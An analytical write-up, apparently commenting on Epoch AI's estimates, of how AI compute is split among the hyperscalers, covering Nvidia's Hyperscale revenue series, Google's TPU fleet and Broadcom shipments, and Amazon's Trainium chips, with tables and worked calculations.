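In May 2026 Nvidia replaced these remarks with a regular split of data-center revenue into "Hyperscale" and "AI Clouds, Industrial, & Enterprise". Gizmodo described the change as an attempt to show investors that Nvidia's revenue was diversified, when some doubted its growth could last. Jensen Huang, then chief executive, told analysts that the business had become large enough for a breakdown to be helpful. Nvidia has an interest in making the Hyperscale share look small, but the new figures are a big improvement because they are exact and go back to early 2024.

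Nvidia published the first version in May, defining Hyperscale as the public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies. In August it moved one unnamed company into Hyperscale because the company's business model had changed, and revised the whole series to match. The table shows both versions as percentages of data-center revenue, beside Nvidia's remarks at the time.

| Quarter ending | Nvidia's remark | Hyperscale, May version | Hyperscale, August version |
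|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | cloud providers, about 45% | 40% | 51% |
| January 2025 | large cloud providers, about 50% | 54% | 56% |
| April 2025 | large cloud providers, just under 50% | 45% | 57% |
| July 2025 | large cloud providers, about 50% | 58% | 59% |
| October 2025 | none | 59% | 69% |
| January 2026 | hyperscalers, slightly over 50% | 54% | 68% |
| April 2026 | hyperscalers, about 50% | 50% | 57% |
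| July 2026 | – | – | 55% |

For the quarter to January 2026, the revision raised the share from 54% to 68% although no chips had changed hands.

The May version also casts doubt on how Epoch AI reads the older remarks. If four cloud companies had bought just under 50% in the quarter to April 2025, adding Meta should have brought Hyperscale to about 60%, but it was 45%. The quarter to July 2024 has the same problem. In those quarters, Nvidia's "cloud service providers" must have included some firms that it later left out of Hyperscale, perhaps neoclouds. The January and July 2025 figures fit Epoch AI's reading well.

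Nvidia reported data-center revenue of $107.6 billion for its latest quarter, which ended in October 2026, and $60.1 billion (56%) of that came from Hyperscale, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Hyperscale grew 23% from the previous quarter and the rest of the data-center business grew 18%, although Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, had forecast in August that customers outside Hyperscale would drive the quarter's growth, according to the transcript in FactSet's *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). The decline in the hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's sales may therefore have stopped.

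Kress also said that some of the growth outside Hyperscale came from hyperscalers renting neocloud capacity to supplement their own, so Nvidia's split understates how much of its output hyperscalers use.

### The company that moved

The moved company's purchases, calculated by subtracting the May version from the August one, were $6.1 billion in the year to January 2025, $18.1 billion in the following year and $5.2 billion in the quarter to April 2026. Nvidia has not named the company, but Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management, quoted by Benzinga (2026), believes it is SpaceX, which owns xAI.

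The amounts fit, since xAI's first Memphis data center holds about 200,000 Hopper GPUs and $6.1 billion would buy that many at about $30,000 each. That price is in the middle of the $20,000 to $40,000 range that Epoch AI used for the H100 in its 2024 estimate. Munster's own percentages fit less well. He estimates that SpaceX accounted for about 5% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2026 and about 3% in the quarter before, but $5.2 billion was 6% of revenue in that earlier quarter.

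If the company is SpaceX, xAI owned far more compute at the end of 2025 than the 554,000 H100e in Epoch AI's figures. At $50,000 per GB200 with networking, $18.1 billion buys about 360,000 GPUs:

360,000 GB200 × 2.53 ≈ 910,000 H100e

Adding the 167,000 H100e that xAI already had at the end of 2024 brings the total to almost 1.1 million, about twice Epoch AI's figure. Much of the gap is probably due to timing, because Epoch AI mostly counts xAI's chips once they are running, and xAI made nearly three quarters of the year's purchases in its second half.

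The May version is better for estimating the five hyperscalers' purchases because it leaves this company out, but it only runs through April 2026. Subtracting Munster's 5% from the July 2026 figure leaves about 49% of data-center revenue for the other Hyperscale customers, a little less than in April.

### How analysts divide the group

Two public estimates break down the hyperscalers' purchases by company. In late 2024, the research firm Omdia estimated how many Hopper GPUs each had bought that year. Bloomberg analysts have estimated each company's share of Nvidia's total revenue, most recently in January 2025.

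| Company | Omdia: Hoppers bought in 2024 | Omdia, scaled to share of total revenue | Bloomberg: share of total revenue | Epoch AI: share of data-center revenue, 2024 | Epoch AI: same, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 485,000 | 18% | 19% | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 224,000 | 8.4% | 9.3% | 11% | about 13% |
| Amazon | 196,000 | 7.4% | 7.5% | 8% | about 9% |
| Google | 169,000 | 6.3% | 5.6% | 8% | about 9% |
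| Oracle | 125,000 | 4.7% | – | about 5% | 7–8% |

To compare the two estimates, Epoch AI scales Omdia's counts so that the five firms add up to 45% of Nvidia's revenue, a total it chose to match Bloomberg's. This makes the overall levels similar by design, so only the proportions between firms can test whether the estimates agree. In both, Microsoft bought a little over twice as much as Meta. Sources at Nvidia also told The Information that Microsoft was the biggest customer of 2024, which lends some support to this result.

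The estimates agree less well on Amazon and Google. Both estimates put Amazon ahead, but in August 2024 Bloomberg put Google ahead, with 7% to Amazon's 6%.

Bloomberg's percentages also need converting, because they are shares of all Nvidia's revenue, including gaming. Epoch AI assumes that the hyperscalers buy only data-center products. These made up about 88% of revenue in 2024, so Meta's rounded share of 9.5% becomes:

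9.5% ÷ 0.88 ≈ 11% of data-center revenue

Nvidia's annual report supports the figure of 88% for data centers' share of revenue. Data centers brought in $115.2 billion of the company's $130.5 billion in the year to January 2025.

Epoch AI had no analysts' split for the rest of 2025, so it adjusted the 2024 shares to fit newer evidence. It raised Amazon by one point and lowered Google by one to reflect Bloomberg's latest estimate. It then added about two points to each to bring the four cloud companies close to the 50% that Nvidia reported for them. Applied in sequence, these changes would put Amazon at 11% and Google at 9%, but Epoch AI's summary gives both about 9%. The lower figure for Amazon may be an average for the year, since Epoch AI cut every hyperscaler's share in the final quarter.

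Its reasons for ruling out extreme values are stronger. Amazon and Google each ordered $10 billion or more of Blackwell chips, about 5% of Nvidia's data-center revenue for 2025. Both presumably bought other Nvidia chips too, so a share of 5% or less is unlikely. A share of 15% would leave too little for Microsoft and Meta, given what they spent.

The only newer evidence is about Amazon. In August 2026, Nvidia announced that Amazon's cloud division would deploy 2 million more GPUs over the next eight quarters, according to FactSet. At $50,000 each, that comes to $12.5 billion a quarter, or about 12% of Nvidia's latest quarterly data-center revenue. Nvidia expects its revenue to grow by about 70% in the next fiscal year, which would lower Amazon's share, while higher prices for newer chips would raise it. A share of around 9% therefore still looks reasonable.

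### The capital-expenditure check

Hyperscalers publish their total capital expenditure but not how much of it they spend on AI chips. The totals are most informative for Microsoft and Meta, which rely mainly on Nvidia. Google and Amazon also spend heavily on chips they design themselves, and Amazon spends heavily on warehouses too.

Epoch AI multiplies each company's estimated share by Nvidia's data-center revenue and asks whether the result is a plausible part of its capex. For Meta, which spent $72 billion in 2025, the calculation is:

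11% × $194 billion ≈ $21 billion, or 30% of Meta's capex

13% × $194 billion ≈ $25 billion, or 35% of Meta's capex

If Meta's share of Nvidia's sales had stayed at 11%, the fraction of Meta's capex going to Nvidia would have fallen between 2024 and 2025. That seems wrong, because AI was presumably the main reason Meta's spending grew so fast. With a share of 13% to 14%, the fraction would have risen slightly, so Epoch AI raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%. For Microsoft, a 21% share means about $41 billion, or 37% of its roughly $110 billion in capex.

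The check doesn't prove that 13% is right. Spending on land, buildings and power equipment could have grown even faster than spending on chips, in which case Nvidia's share of capex would have fallen while Meta's AI effort expanded. Epoch AI also estimated Nvidia purchases directly from capex and got 11% for Meta and 18% for Microsoft. The evidence for raising Meta's share is therefore mixed, and any figure from 11% to 14% would be consistent with its spending.

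### Oracle

There is less evidence on Oracle. The only figure for 2024 is Omdia's estimate of 125,000 Hopper GPUs, which implies about 5% of Nvidia's data-center revenue when compared with the estimates for Microsoft and Meta. For earlier years, there is little beyond Nvidia's October 2022 announcement that Oracle would add "tens of thousands" of A100s and H100s. Nvidia sold over a million GPUs in 2023, so Oracle's share that year was probably a few percent.

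For 2025, Epoch AI relies on capex. Oracle's capex rose from about $11 billion in 2024 to $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025. Capex at Microsoft, Meta and Oracle was then in a ratio of roughly 3:2:1, which would give Oracle about 6% of Nvidia's data-center revenue. Epoch AI raised the estimate to 7–8% because Oracle leases its data centers and says that the "vast majority" of its capex is spent on computing equipment.

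Even 7.5% may be too low. That share comes to about $14.5 billion, or 42% of Oracle's capex, which is not much more than Microsoft's 37%, even though Microsoft also has to pay for buildings. If Nvidia products took 60% of Oracle's capex, its share would be about 11%. But 60% may be too high, because Oracle also buys equipment for ordinary cloud computing and has said that AI doesn't account for all of its cloud growth.

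The Abilene data center offers a rough check on Oracle's share. Epoch AI estimates that Oracle had installed about 250,000 H100e there by September 2025. A share of 7–8% implies that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e in the first three quarters of the year, so about half would have gone to Abilene. That is plausible for Oracle's largest project, but a third or two thirds would be plausible too, so the check is consistent with any share from 6% to 11%.

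### Correcting for the hyperscalers' discount

Hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's chips is larger than their share of its revenue because they pay less than the average customer. SemiAnalysis reports that they get servers for about 5–10% less than neoclouds do.

Epoch AI derives a correction. Let P be the full price, d the hyperscalers' discount and h their share of the chips sold. Hyperscalers pay P(1 − d) and everyone else pays P, so the average price is:

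h × P(1 − d) + (1 − h) × P = P(1 − hd)

Dividing the average price by the hyperscalers' price shows how many more chips they get per dollar than the average customer:

P(1 − hd) ÷ P(1 − d) = (1 − hd) ÷ (1 − d)

With h = 0.5, the two ends of the reported range give:

d = 5%: 0.975 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1.03

d = 10%: 0.95 ÷ 0.90 ≈ 1.06

Microsoft, which accounts for 21% of revenue, therefore gets about 21.6% to 22.2% of the chips. Customers who pay full price get a share of the chips that is 2.5% to 5% smaller than their share of revenue.

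Nvidia's 50% is a share of revenue, whereas h is a share of chips, but allowing for the difference lowers the second factor only from 1.056 to 1.053. The larger uncertainty is whether neoclouds are typical of the other customers. If businesses and government-backed projects pay more than neoclouds do, the correction should be bigger.

### Testing the shares

Omdia's counts are lower than Epoch AI's. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 2.7 million Hoppers in 2024 and attributes 53% of them, or about 1.43 million, to the five firms. That is a fifth more than the 1.2 million that Omdia counted. Scaling up Omdia's counts fixes this only if Omdia missed the same fraction of every firm's purchases, and it may not have. Meta's own plan for 2024, which the company never confirmed it had met, was 1.5 times Omdia's count for Meta.

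Chips made for China cause a further error. Epoch AI leaves them out of the chips it divides among the five firms, because US hyperscalers don't buy them. But it divides the remaining chips using each firm's share of all data-center revenue, which includes the China sales, so the shares it uses are too low. Nvidia reported that $4.6 billion of its $39.1 billion in data-center revenue in the quarter to April 2025 came from Hopper products shipped to China. A firm that accounted for 21% of the total would have accounted for about 24% of the revenue without those products. The error is larger than the discount correction for that quarter, but it matters much less for 2025 as a whole, because US restrictions on the H20 later cut off most of these sales.

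Nvidia's new series makes it possible to check the five firms' combined share, which Epoch AI could not do when it set its shares in April 2026. In the May version, Hyperscale made up 54.5% of data-center revenue in the year to January 2026, close to Epoch AI's estimate of "over 55%" for the five firms. The year before, it made up 47%, against Epoch AI's 53%. Chips for China may account for most of that gap. If they brought in a tenth of revenue, 47% of the total would be 52% of the rest. Nvidia does not list the companies in Hyperscale, so the category could include Chinese internet companies, in which case the five firms' true share would be lower.

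There is no such check for the shares that Epoch AI extrapolates back to 2023, but errors in them would have little effect on later totals. If Microsoft bought 15% of the million or so GPUs that Nvidia sold in 2023, rather than the estimated 21%, the estimate of its total at the end of 2025 would be too high by about 60,000 H100e, or less than 2%.

Epoch AI's totals include chips that server makers still hold, which adds uncertainty about timing. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so chips sold in the last month of the year made up about 9% of it. If assembly and delivery take a month, the estimates of the five firms' Nvidia holdings at the end of 2025 were too high by roughly 9%. The delay raises the estimates for all five firms, so it should have little effect on their ranking.

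## How large is Google's fleet of its own chips?

Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs amounted to about 3.7 million H100e at the end of 2025 (90% interval 3.1 to 4.5 million), up from about 0.9 million a year earlier. The 2025 total was roughly three quarters of Google's AI compute. Until 2026, Google owned all of its TPUs, but few people outside the company and its suppliers knew how many there were. Nvidia's total sales, by contrast, are fairly well known, and the hard part is working out who bought the chips.

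Counts of AI compute long left out TPUs because Google used the chips itself or rented them out through its cloud, so no other company reported buying any. A count based on Nvidia's sales misses them, and so does a list of GPU clusters such as Air Street Press's. Google designs the overall architecture, and Broadcom turns it into a physical design, orders the chips from TSMC and supplies them to Google. Google doesn't report what it spends on TPUs, so the best public evidence of its purchases is Broadcom's revenue.

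### What Google pays Broadcom

Broadcom reports its revenue from AI semiconductors every quarter. The figure combines networking chips with custom accelerators, which Broadcom calls XPUs and which include the TPU. Its executives have said that XPUs bring in about 65% to 70% of the total. In fiscal 2024 Broadcom had two main XPU customers, Google and Meta, and Meta reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom that year. Epoch AI subtracts Meta's spending to get Google's:

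$12.2 billion × 65–70% ≈ $8–8.5 billion for all XPUs

$8–8.5 billion − $1 billion ≈ $7–7.5 billion for TPUs

There is no such figure to subtract for fiscal 2025. Broadcom's AI revenue was almost exactly $20 billion, which implies about $13 billion for XPUs. Epoch AI attributes about 90% of that to Google, or roughly $12 billion. Other analysts put Google's spending at $11 billion to $13 billion. Epoch AI also scales up the 2024 figure by the growth in Google's capex, about 75%, and gets $12 billion to $13 billion. This check is weak because it assumes that TPUs made up the same share of Google's spending in both years.

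### The price of a TPU

To turn dollars into chips, Epoch AI needs a price, and Google doesn't publish what it pays. The group therefore estimates what each generation costs to make. It adds up the processor die (from TSMC's wafer prices and the share of dies that work), the high-bandwidth memory, the packaging that joins the two, and the circuit board, power delivery and testing. It then adds Broadcom's gross margin:

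price = cost ÷ (1 − margin)

At a margin of 60%, a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 sells for $2,500.

| Generation | Google's preview announcement | Cost to make | Price to Google | Median price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4i | early 2020 | $700–1,100 | $1,700–3,200 | $2,300 |
| v4 | May 2022 | $1,100–1,500 | $2,700–4,500 | $3,400 |
| v5e | August 2023 | $950–1,400 | $2,000–3,500 | $2,700 |
| v5p | December 2023 | $2,300–2,900 | $5,000–7,600 | $6,000 |
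| v6e (Trillium) | October 2024 | $1,600–1,900 | $3,400–5,000 | $4,100 |
| v7 (Ironwood) | November 2025 | $4,600–5,500 | $9,800–14,700 | $12,000 |

Broadcom's profit margin on the chips is the least certain input. Hock Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, said in early 2024 that custom chips could earn margins similar to the company's overall gross margin, then about 75%. During 2025 Broadcom consistently described its custom-chip margins as lower than that, and the bank UBS estimated 55%. When an analyst suggested 45% to 50% in early 2026, Tan rejected the idea and said margins on AI chips would be broadly in line with those in the rest of the semiconductor business. Epoch AI uses a range of 50% to 65%. Compared with a 60% margin, a 50% margin implies 25% more chips for the same revenue, and a 65% margin implies about 12% fewer.

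Outside estimates agree well on the older chips. One semiconductor research firm put the v5e at $3,000, the v5p at $6,000 and the v6e at $4,000. Estimates differ more for the v7, the generation that matters most from late 2025 onwards. The same firm put it at $8,000, while The Information reported $12,000 and another analyst estimated $13,000.

### From dollars to chips

The last unknown is which chips Google was buying in each quarter. The cheaper "e" models are built mainly for inference, while the v5p and v7 have more memory and suit training. Epoch AI believes that TPU production switches quickly from one generation to the next within each of these two lines, whereas Nvidia's generations overlap for several quarters. For example, the v6e replaced the v5e in late 2024, while production of the v5p continued. Epoch AI assumes that v5p output stayed roughly constant through fiscal 2025, until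 the v7 took over.

The result is roughly 2 million TPUs in each of 2024 and 2025. Google's spending rose by about two thirds between the two years, but so did the average price per chip, from around $3,600 to $6,000.

Compute grew much faster than the number of chips. Google added about 2.8 million H100e of TPUs in 2025, an average of 1.4 H100e per chip. The average for 2024 was at most about 0.45, even if Google added all the TPU compute counted at the end of 2024 during that year.

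Those figures are a little hard to reconcile with one another. By Google's specifications, a v5p is worth about 0.46 H100e and a v6e about 0.93. To reach an average of 1.4, about a third of the year's chips would have to be v7s, even if all the others were v6es:

(1.4 − 0.93) ÷ (2.3 − 0.93) ≈ 34%

That means nearly 700,000 v7s, which seems a lot for a chip that entered production only in the second half of 2025 and, according to Epoch AI, ramped up to large scale in 2026. At the median prices, this mix would also have cost about $13.6 billion, more than the $12 billion estimated for the fiscal year. Some of the difference arises because Broadcom's fiscal 2025 ended on 2 November, so the calendar year includes two later months in which v7 production was rising. Google may also have received somewhat more than 2 million chips. Even so, about 3.4 million H100e would fit the inputs better than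 3.7 million, since it would require about 470,000 v7s and $11.9 billion.

Epoch AI calculates that Google's TPUs from the v5 generation onwards provide about 1,009 H100e per megawatt of IT power. At that rate, a fleet of 3.7 million H100e would draw about 3.7 gigawatts at full load, nearly twice what OpenAI reported for all its compute.

An older Epoch AI count, reported by The Decoder, put Google's TPUs through mid-2024 at the equivalent of at least 600,000 H100s, or a fifth of Nvidia's cumulative sales. By the end of 2025, the fleet was about 28% as large as Nvidia's sales. The sixfold rise to 3.7 million is only a rough guide to growth because the older figure was a minimum and used a different unit.

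### Shipments in 2026

Broadcom has since shipped TPUs much faster. Josh You estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that it shipped about 800,000 in its third fiscal quarter of 2026, which ended on 2 August. That was about 65% more chips than in the previous quarter and twice as much compute. The quarter's shipments provided more than half as much TPU compute as Google had owned at the start of the year.

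The two growth rates differ because the chips became more powerful, going from about 2.1 H100e to 2.5 on average. A TPU v7 is equivalent to 2.3 H100e, so the later quarter probably included some eighth-generation TPUs, although rounding in the published figures could also explain the higher average.

Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4* reports that Broadcom forecast $21.7 billion of AI semiconductor revenue for the following quarter, more than in all of fiscal 2025. This revenue can't be converted directly into a number of TPUs, because Broadcom's other custom-chip customers are growing too, and each new customer makes the subtraction used for 2024 harder to repeat. According to MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, Tan said on the June call that Broadcom had delivered the first silicon for OpenAI's own chip and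 expected production in late 2026. Shipments to two other customers were due to begin at about the same time, and deliveries of a 1-gigawatt order from Meta were due to begin in the second half of 2027. HSBC expected Google's share of Broadcom's custom-chip revenue to fall to 78% in 2026.

Estimates based on Broadcom's revenue may also start to miss some TPUs, because Google has begun working with a second chip designer, Taiwan's MediaTek. Counterpoint Research's *AI Server Compute ASIC Shipments to Triple by 2027* (2026) treats the partnership as a growing source of competition for Broadcom.

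### When TPUs began to leave Google

Until the end of 2025, every TPU that Broadcom delivered became part of Google's fleet. According to SemiAnalysis, the v7 is the first TPU generation that outsiders can buy as well as rent.

The first large buyer was Anthropic, which already rented TPUs through Google Cloud. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that in December 2025 Tan named Anthropic as the customer behind a $10 billion order that Broadcom had previously disclosed without naming the buyer. By early 2026 Anthropic's orders for v7 TPUs had reached $21 billion. Epoch AI assumes that few or none of these chips arrived in 2025, because Broadcom's executives spoke in December of orders, not deliveries.

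In 2026, the number of TPUs produced stopped matching the number Google holds. Tan's 1-gigawatt target for Anthropic is usually converted to about 600,000 chips, or 1.4 million H100e, on the assumption that he meant IT power. If he meant the power of the whole facility, the target would equal between 350,000 and 530,000 chips.

How much does this change the estimate for Google? Adding Broadcom's shipments in its second and third fiscal quarters to the stock at the end of 2025 gives:

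3.7 million + 1 million + 2 million = 6.7 million H100e

This leaves out January, which fell in Broadcom's first fiscal quarter. If Anthropic had received the whole gigawatt by August, and no other outside company had received large deliveries, Google would have about 5.3 million H100e of TPUs left. Its own TPU fleet would still have grown by more than 40% in seven months. Counting all of the shipments as Google's would overstate its fleet by about a quarter.

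Whether a TPU counts as Google's now depends on the contract. SemiAnalysis reported in November 2025 that Anthropic had committed to over a million TPUs. It would buy about 400,000 directly and rent about 600,000 through Google Cloud. Google still owns the rented chips, but Anthropic may not own the rest. Its filing for a stock market listing shows $161.2 billion of five-year leases for TPU systems through Broadcom, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. If Anthropic is leasing chips it was at first expected to buy, a financing company or a data-center operator may own them. Epoch AI links the Broadcom orders to a site that the neocloud Fluidstack is developing with Anthropic, and describes the project's ownership as complicated.

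Outside sales also make it harder to estimate chip numbers from revenue. If the $21 billion pays for the 600,000 chips, the price is $35,000 each, almost three times the $12,000 that Google is thought to pay. Dividing the first $10 billion order by SemiAnalysis's figure of 400,000 chips gives $25,000 each. Outsiders pay more partly because they buy complete systems. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, described a TPU system as a combination of hardware and software, with computing, storage and networking assembled together (Haranas 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). Dividing revenue from these systems by the price of a bare chip would overstate the number of TPUs by a factor of two or three.

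Google now also sells TPU systems, and in October 2026 called them "a meaningful contributor" to Google Cloud's growth without giving a figure. Google Cloud's quarterly revenue was about $15.6 billion higher than a year earlier. If TPU systems accounted for 25% of that increase, for example, and cost $25,000 to $35,000 per chip, Google would have sold between 110,000 and 160,000 chips in the quarter. That would be a noticeable share of output, but most TPUs would still have stayed with Google or gone to Anthropic.

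Meta entered talks about multibillion-dollar TPU deployments in February 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), but the talks don't show that Meta holds any TPUs. In October The Information reported that OpenAI planned to buy TPUs; the terms are not public. Oracle announced in the same week that it would offer eighth-generation TPUs in its cloud from 2027, and Parekh cites The Information's report that Oracle is buying the chips. A TPU sold to Oracle or Meta leaves Google's total but stays within the combined total of the five hyperscalers, so only sales to firms outside the group, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, reduce the group's share.

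### How far to trust the count

The biggest risk is probably a wrong production mix. Epoch AI bases the mix largely on conversations with TPU experts and analysts, since Google and the press reveal little about it. A billion dollars buys very different amounts of compute depending on the generation:

| Generation | Chips for $1 billion | H100e for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| v5p | 167,000 | 77,000 |
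| v6e | 244,000 | 226,000 |
| v7 | 83,000 | 192,000 |

If Epoch AI has the date of the switch to the v7 slightly wrong, its estimate of the number of chips would change a lot, but its estimate of total compute would barely change, because the v6e and v7 offer similar compute per dollar. Confusing v5p with v6e purchases would matter more, since moving $1 billion from one to the other changes the total by about 150,000 H100e, or 4% of the fleet.

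The estimate also depends on what Google pays for each v7. If the price is $8,000 instead of $12,000, each billion dollars spent on v7s buys 290,000 H100e, or 50% more. The published interval allows for uncertainty in prices, margins and the mix, but not for mistakes in the model's structure. Without Epoch AI's upward revision in January 2026, the current estimate of 3.7 million would be about 2.7 million, which is below the bottom of the current interval, and another change of that size is possible.

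Supply chain estimates give some independent support to Epoch AI's chip counts. Epoch AI calculates how much memory, packaging and how many processor wafers the chips would have consumed, and compares the results with estimates from firms such as JP Morgan and TrendForce. It finds that its annual figures agree with several of them. A large error in TPU volumes should show up as a mismatch, but a modest one could easily go unnoticed because converting chips into wafers involves uncertain assumptions.

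The data mostly leave out TPUs from before 2023, but those chips were weak by current standards, which limits the effect on the total. The table accompanying Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* lists 20,656 v4i chips as 1,440 H100e, or 0.07 each. A million of them would add 70,000 H100e, about 2% of the fleet at the end of 2025.

Peak speed may understate what TPUs can do. Tom's Hardware cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that TPUs sustain about 90% of their peak on transformers, the usual design for language models, compared with 70% to 80% for GPUs. Both figures are far above what developers usually report from large training runs, so the ratio between them is more informative. If the ratio is right, Google's TPUs are equivalent to 4.2 to 4.8 million H100s, 12% to 29% more than their H100e total. Epoch AI considers the H100e conversion most accurate for training, so for inference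 the adjustment could raise or lower the total.

Broadcom has also shipped more TPUs than are in use. Epoch AI considers 69% of Google's chips operational at the end of 2025. If the same share applies to TPUs, about 2.6 million H100e of them were running. Tan has said that Broadcom accounts for this gap in its forecasts. "We can ship significantly more," he told analysts in September, but he questioned whether customers would deploy the chips on time, according to Millward's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026).

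Google's continued purchases of Nvidia GPUs are compatible with the estimate that it has millions of its own TPUs. One reason for the purchases is that many cloud customers want Nvidia hardware and might otherwise move to other clouds. Another, according to an industry analyst quoted by Epoch AI, is that Google prefers TPUs but cannot get enough of them to fill its data centers. That shortage would also help explain why Google rents GPUs from SpaceX.

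## How many chips of their own design do Amazon, Microsoft and Meta run?

Amazon is the only hyperscaler besides Google with a very large fleet of its own AI chips. By early 2026 it had about 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, equal to roughly 920,000 H100e. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its MTIA chips, but each has so little computing power that together they probably equal less than 200,000 H100e. Microsoft has published no count of its Maia chips. Most of the non-Nvidia compute that Meta and Microsoft own comes from AMD.

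### Why a cloud company designs chips

The main reason is cost. Trainium2 costs Amazon about $4,000 per chip, according to a SemiAnalysis estimate that Epoch AI considers plausible, while an H100 sells for more than $20,000. Trainium2 is the slower chip, so the fairer comparison is the price of a given amount of compute:

Trainium2: $4,000 ÷ 0.66 ≈ $6,100 per H100e

GB200: $33,000–42,000 ÷ 2.53 ≈ $13,000–17,000 per H100e

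Amazon owns the chip designer Annapurna Labs. Amazon's outside design partners, Marvell and Alchip, reportedly earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom does from Google's TPU.

Customers save much less than this gap suggests. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said in April 2026 that Trainium2 offered about 30% better price-performance than comparable GPUs, so the same work would cost about 23% less (Amazon, 2026). Amazon has to pay for servers, networking, power and buildings whichever chip it uses, and it presumably keeps part of the difference as profit.

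A second set of figures gives a similar answer, that customers saved roughly a quarter by using Amazon's chips. *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026) reported from the earnings call that they saved more than $2 billion in the third quarter of 2026. CRN's *Amazon Q2 Earnings* put the chip business at an annual rate of more than $25 billion, or just over $6 billion a quarter, so without the savings customers would have paid about $8 billion. Both figures include Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor, and Amazon may have derived the savings from its own price-performance claims. SemiAnalysis's inference benchmark is better evidence. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Trainium3 beat Nvidia's GB300 on performance per dollar in that benchmark.

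A company that designs its own chips also depends less on Nvidia's supply. But it still needs TSMC's factories and the same kinds of memory as Nvidia, so a shortage of either can delay both companies' chips. According to SemiAnalysis, Amazon spreads this risk by working with several chip partners and buying components from several vendors.

Having a working alternative to Nvidia's chips should help Amazon negotiate lower prices, but this effect is harder to observe. Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%* quotes Jassy's complaint that "the dominant early leaders aren't in a hurry" to offer customers better price-performance. Hyperscalers get a 5–10% discount on Nvidia servers, but that could simply reflect the size of their orders, and there are no public figures comparing what Amazon and Microsoft pay.

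Custom chips are less flexible than Nvidia's GPUs, which run almost any model using software that most AI developers already know. A custom chip suits a narrower range of calculations, and its owner has to write and maintain the software that translates models for it. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (2026) examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on the company's platform and found that many leading developers had trained at least one model on Nvidia chips, while Google was the main user of TPUs. Many developers don't disclose their hardware, so the survey misses some use of other chips. In the online discussion *Amazon launches Trainium3*, one developer described repeatedly turning Trainium down because Amazon's software tended to break outside its standard configurations. This is only an anecdote, but it illustrates why a cloud company can't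 easily find enough small customers to use a million custom chips, and needs a few very large customers or enough work of its own.

### Amazon's Trainium and Inferentia

Amazon designed Inferentia for inference and originally designed Trainium for training. But in February 2026 it said that most of the inference on Bedrock, its service for renting access to AI models, ran on Trainium2. In the same statement, Amazon reported "1.4 million chips landed".

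"Landed" could mean delivered or already running, and the figure probably describes early February, not the end of December. These two ambiguities pull in opposite directions, so Epoch AI uses 1.4 million for the end of 2025 and suggests a margin of about 10%. It estimates that Amazon received about 300,000 of the chips in 2024, 450,000 in the first half of 2025 and 650,000 in the second. Each draws about 870 watts with its share of the server and network:

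1.4 million × 871 W ≈ 1.2 GW of IT power

Before Amazon gave a number, Epoch AI had estimated the total from the Project Rainier data centers, which Amazon built largely for Anthropic. About a million Trainium2 chips were running at two of these sites, and Epoch AI had to guess their share of the whole fleet. One version of the calculation gives 1.9 million chips, with an interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. Amazon's figure is near the bottom of that range, so the two sites held a larger share of the fleet than Epoch AI had assumed. Any estimate scaled up from a few visible data centers depends on a similar guess.

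Estimates of the number of older Amazon chips in 2024 vary fivefold. SemiAnalysis's production data imply about 200,000 Trainium1 and Inferentia chips, while Omdia's count implies about 1 million. An older chip has about 30% of Trainium2's computing power, or 0.2 H100e, so the two estimates are equivalent to only 40,000 and 200,000 H100e.

Epoch AI leaves out Trainium3, which became generally available in December 2025. In February 2025 Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would make about 180,000 Trainium3 chips that year. By Amazon's specifications, each chip equals about 1.27 H100e, so Epoch AI could be leaving out up to 230,000 H100e. The omission is probably much smaller, because Jassy later said that Trainium3 had only started shipping at the beginning of 2026.

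How fast has the fleet grown since? By April 2026 Amazon had deployed more than 2.1 million AI chips in 12 months, according to Converge Digest (2026). In October Jassy said that Amazon was installing one about every 14 seconds, as reported by D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*:

31.5 million seconds a year ÷ 14 ≈ 2.25 million chips a year

Amazon was installing chips only slightly faster in the autumn than over the year to April. At either rate, a year of installations would nearly double the roughly 2.3 million Trainium2 chips and Nvidia GPUs it had at the end of 2025. Neither figure separates Trainium from Nvidia's GPUs. If half of the chips were Trainium3s, Amazon would be adding about 1.4 million H100e a year in chips of its own design, more than all the Trainium and Inferentia compute it had at the end of 2025.

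Trainium4 is due in the second half of 2027 with about ten times the computing power of Trainium3, according to 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速* (2026). Like most chip designers, Amazon tends to quote its newest chips in the number format that gives the highest figure, so the gain in H100e may be smaller. Jassy plans to offer Trainium outside Amazon's own cloud by the end of 2027. The number of Trainium chips produced will then no longer equal the number Amazon owns, as with Google's TPUs.

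### How much of Trainium depends on Anthropic

SemiAnalysis has described Anthropic as the only large outside user of Trainium2, with needs well above Amazon's own. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's share from a memo in which OpenAI told investors that its rival had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. If half of that was Trainium2:

0.7 GW ÷ 1.2 GW ≈ 58% of all Trainium2 capacity

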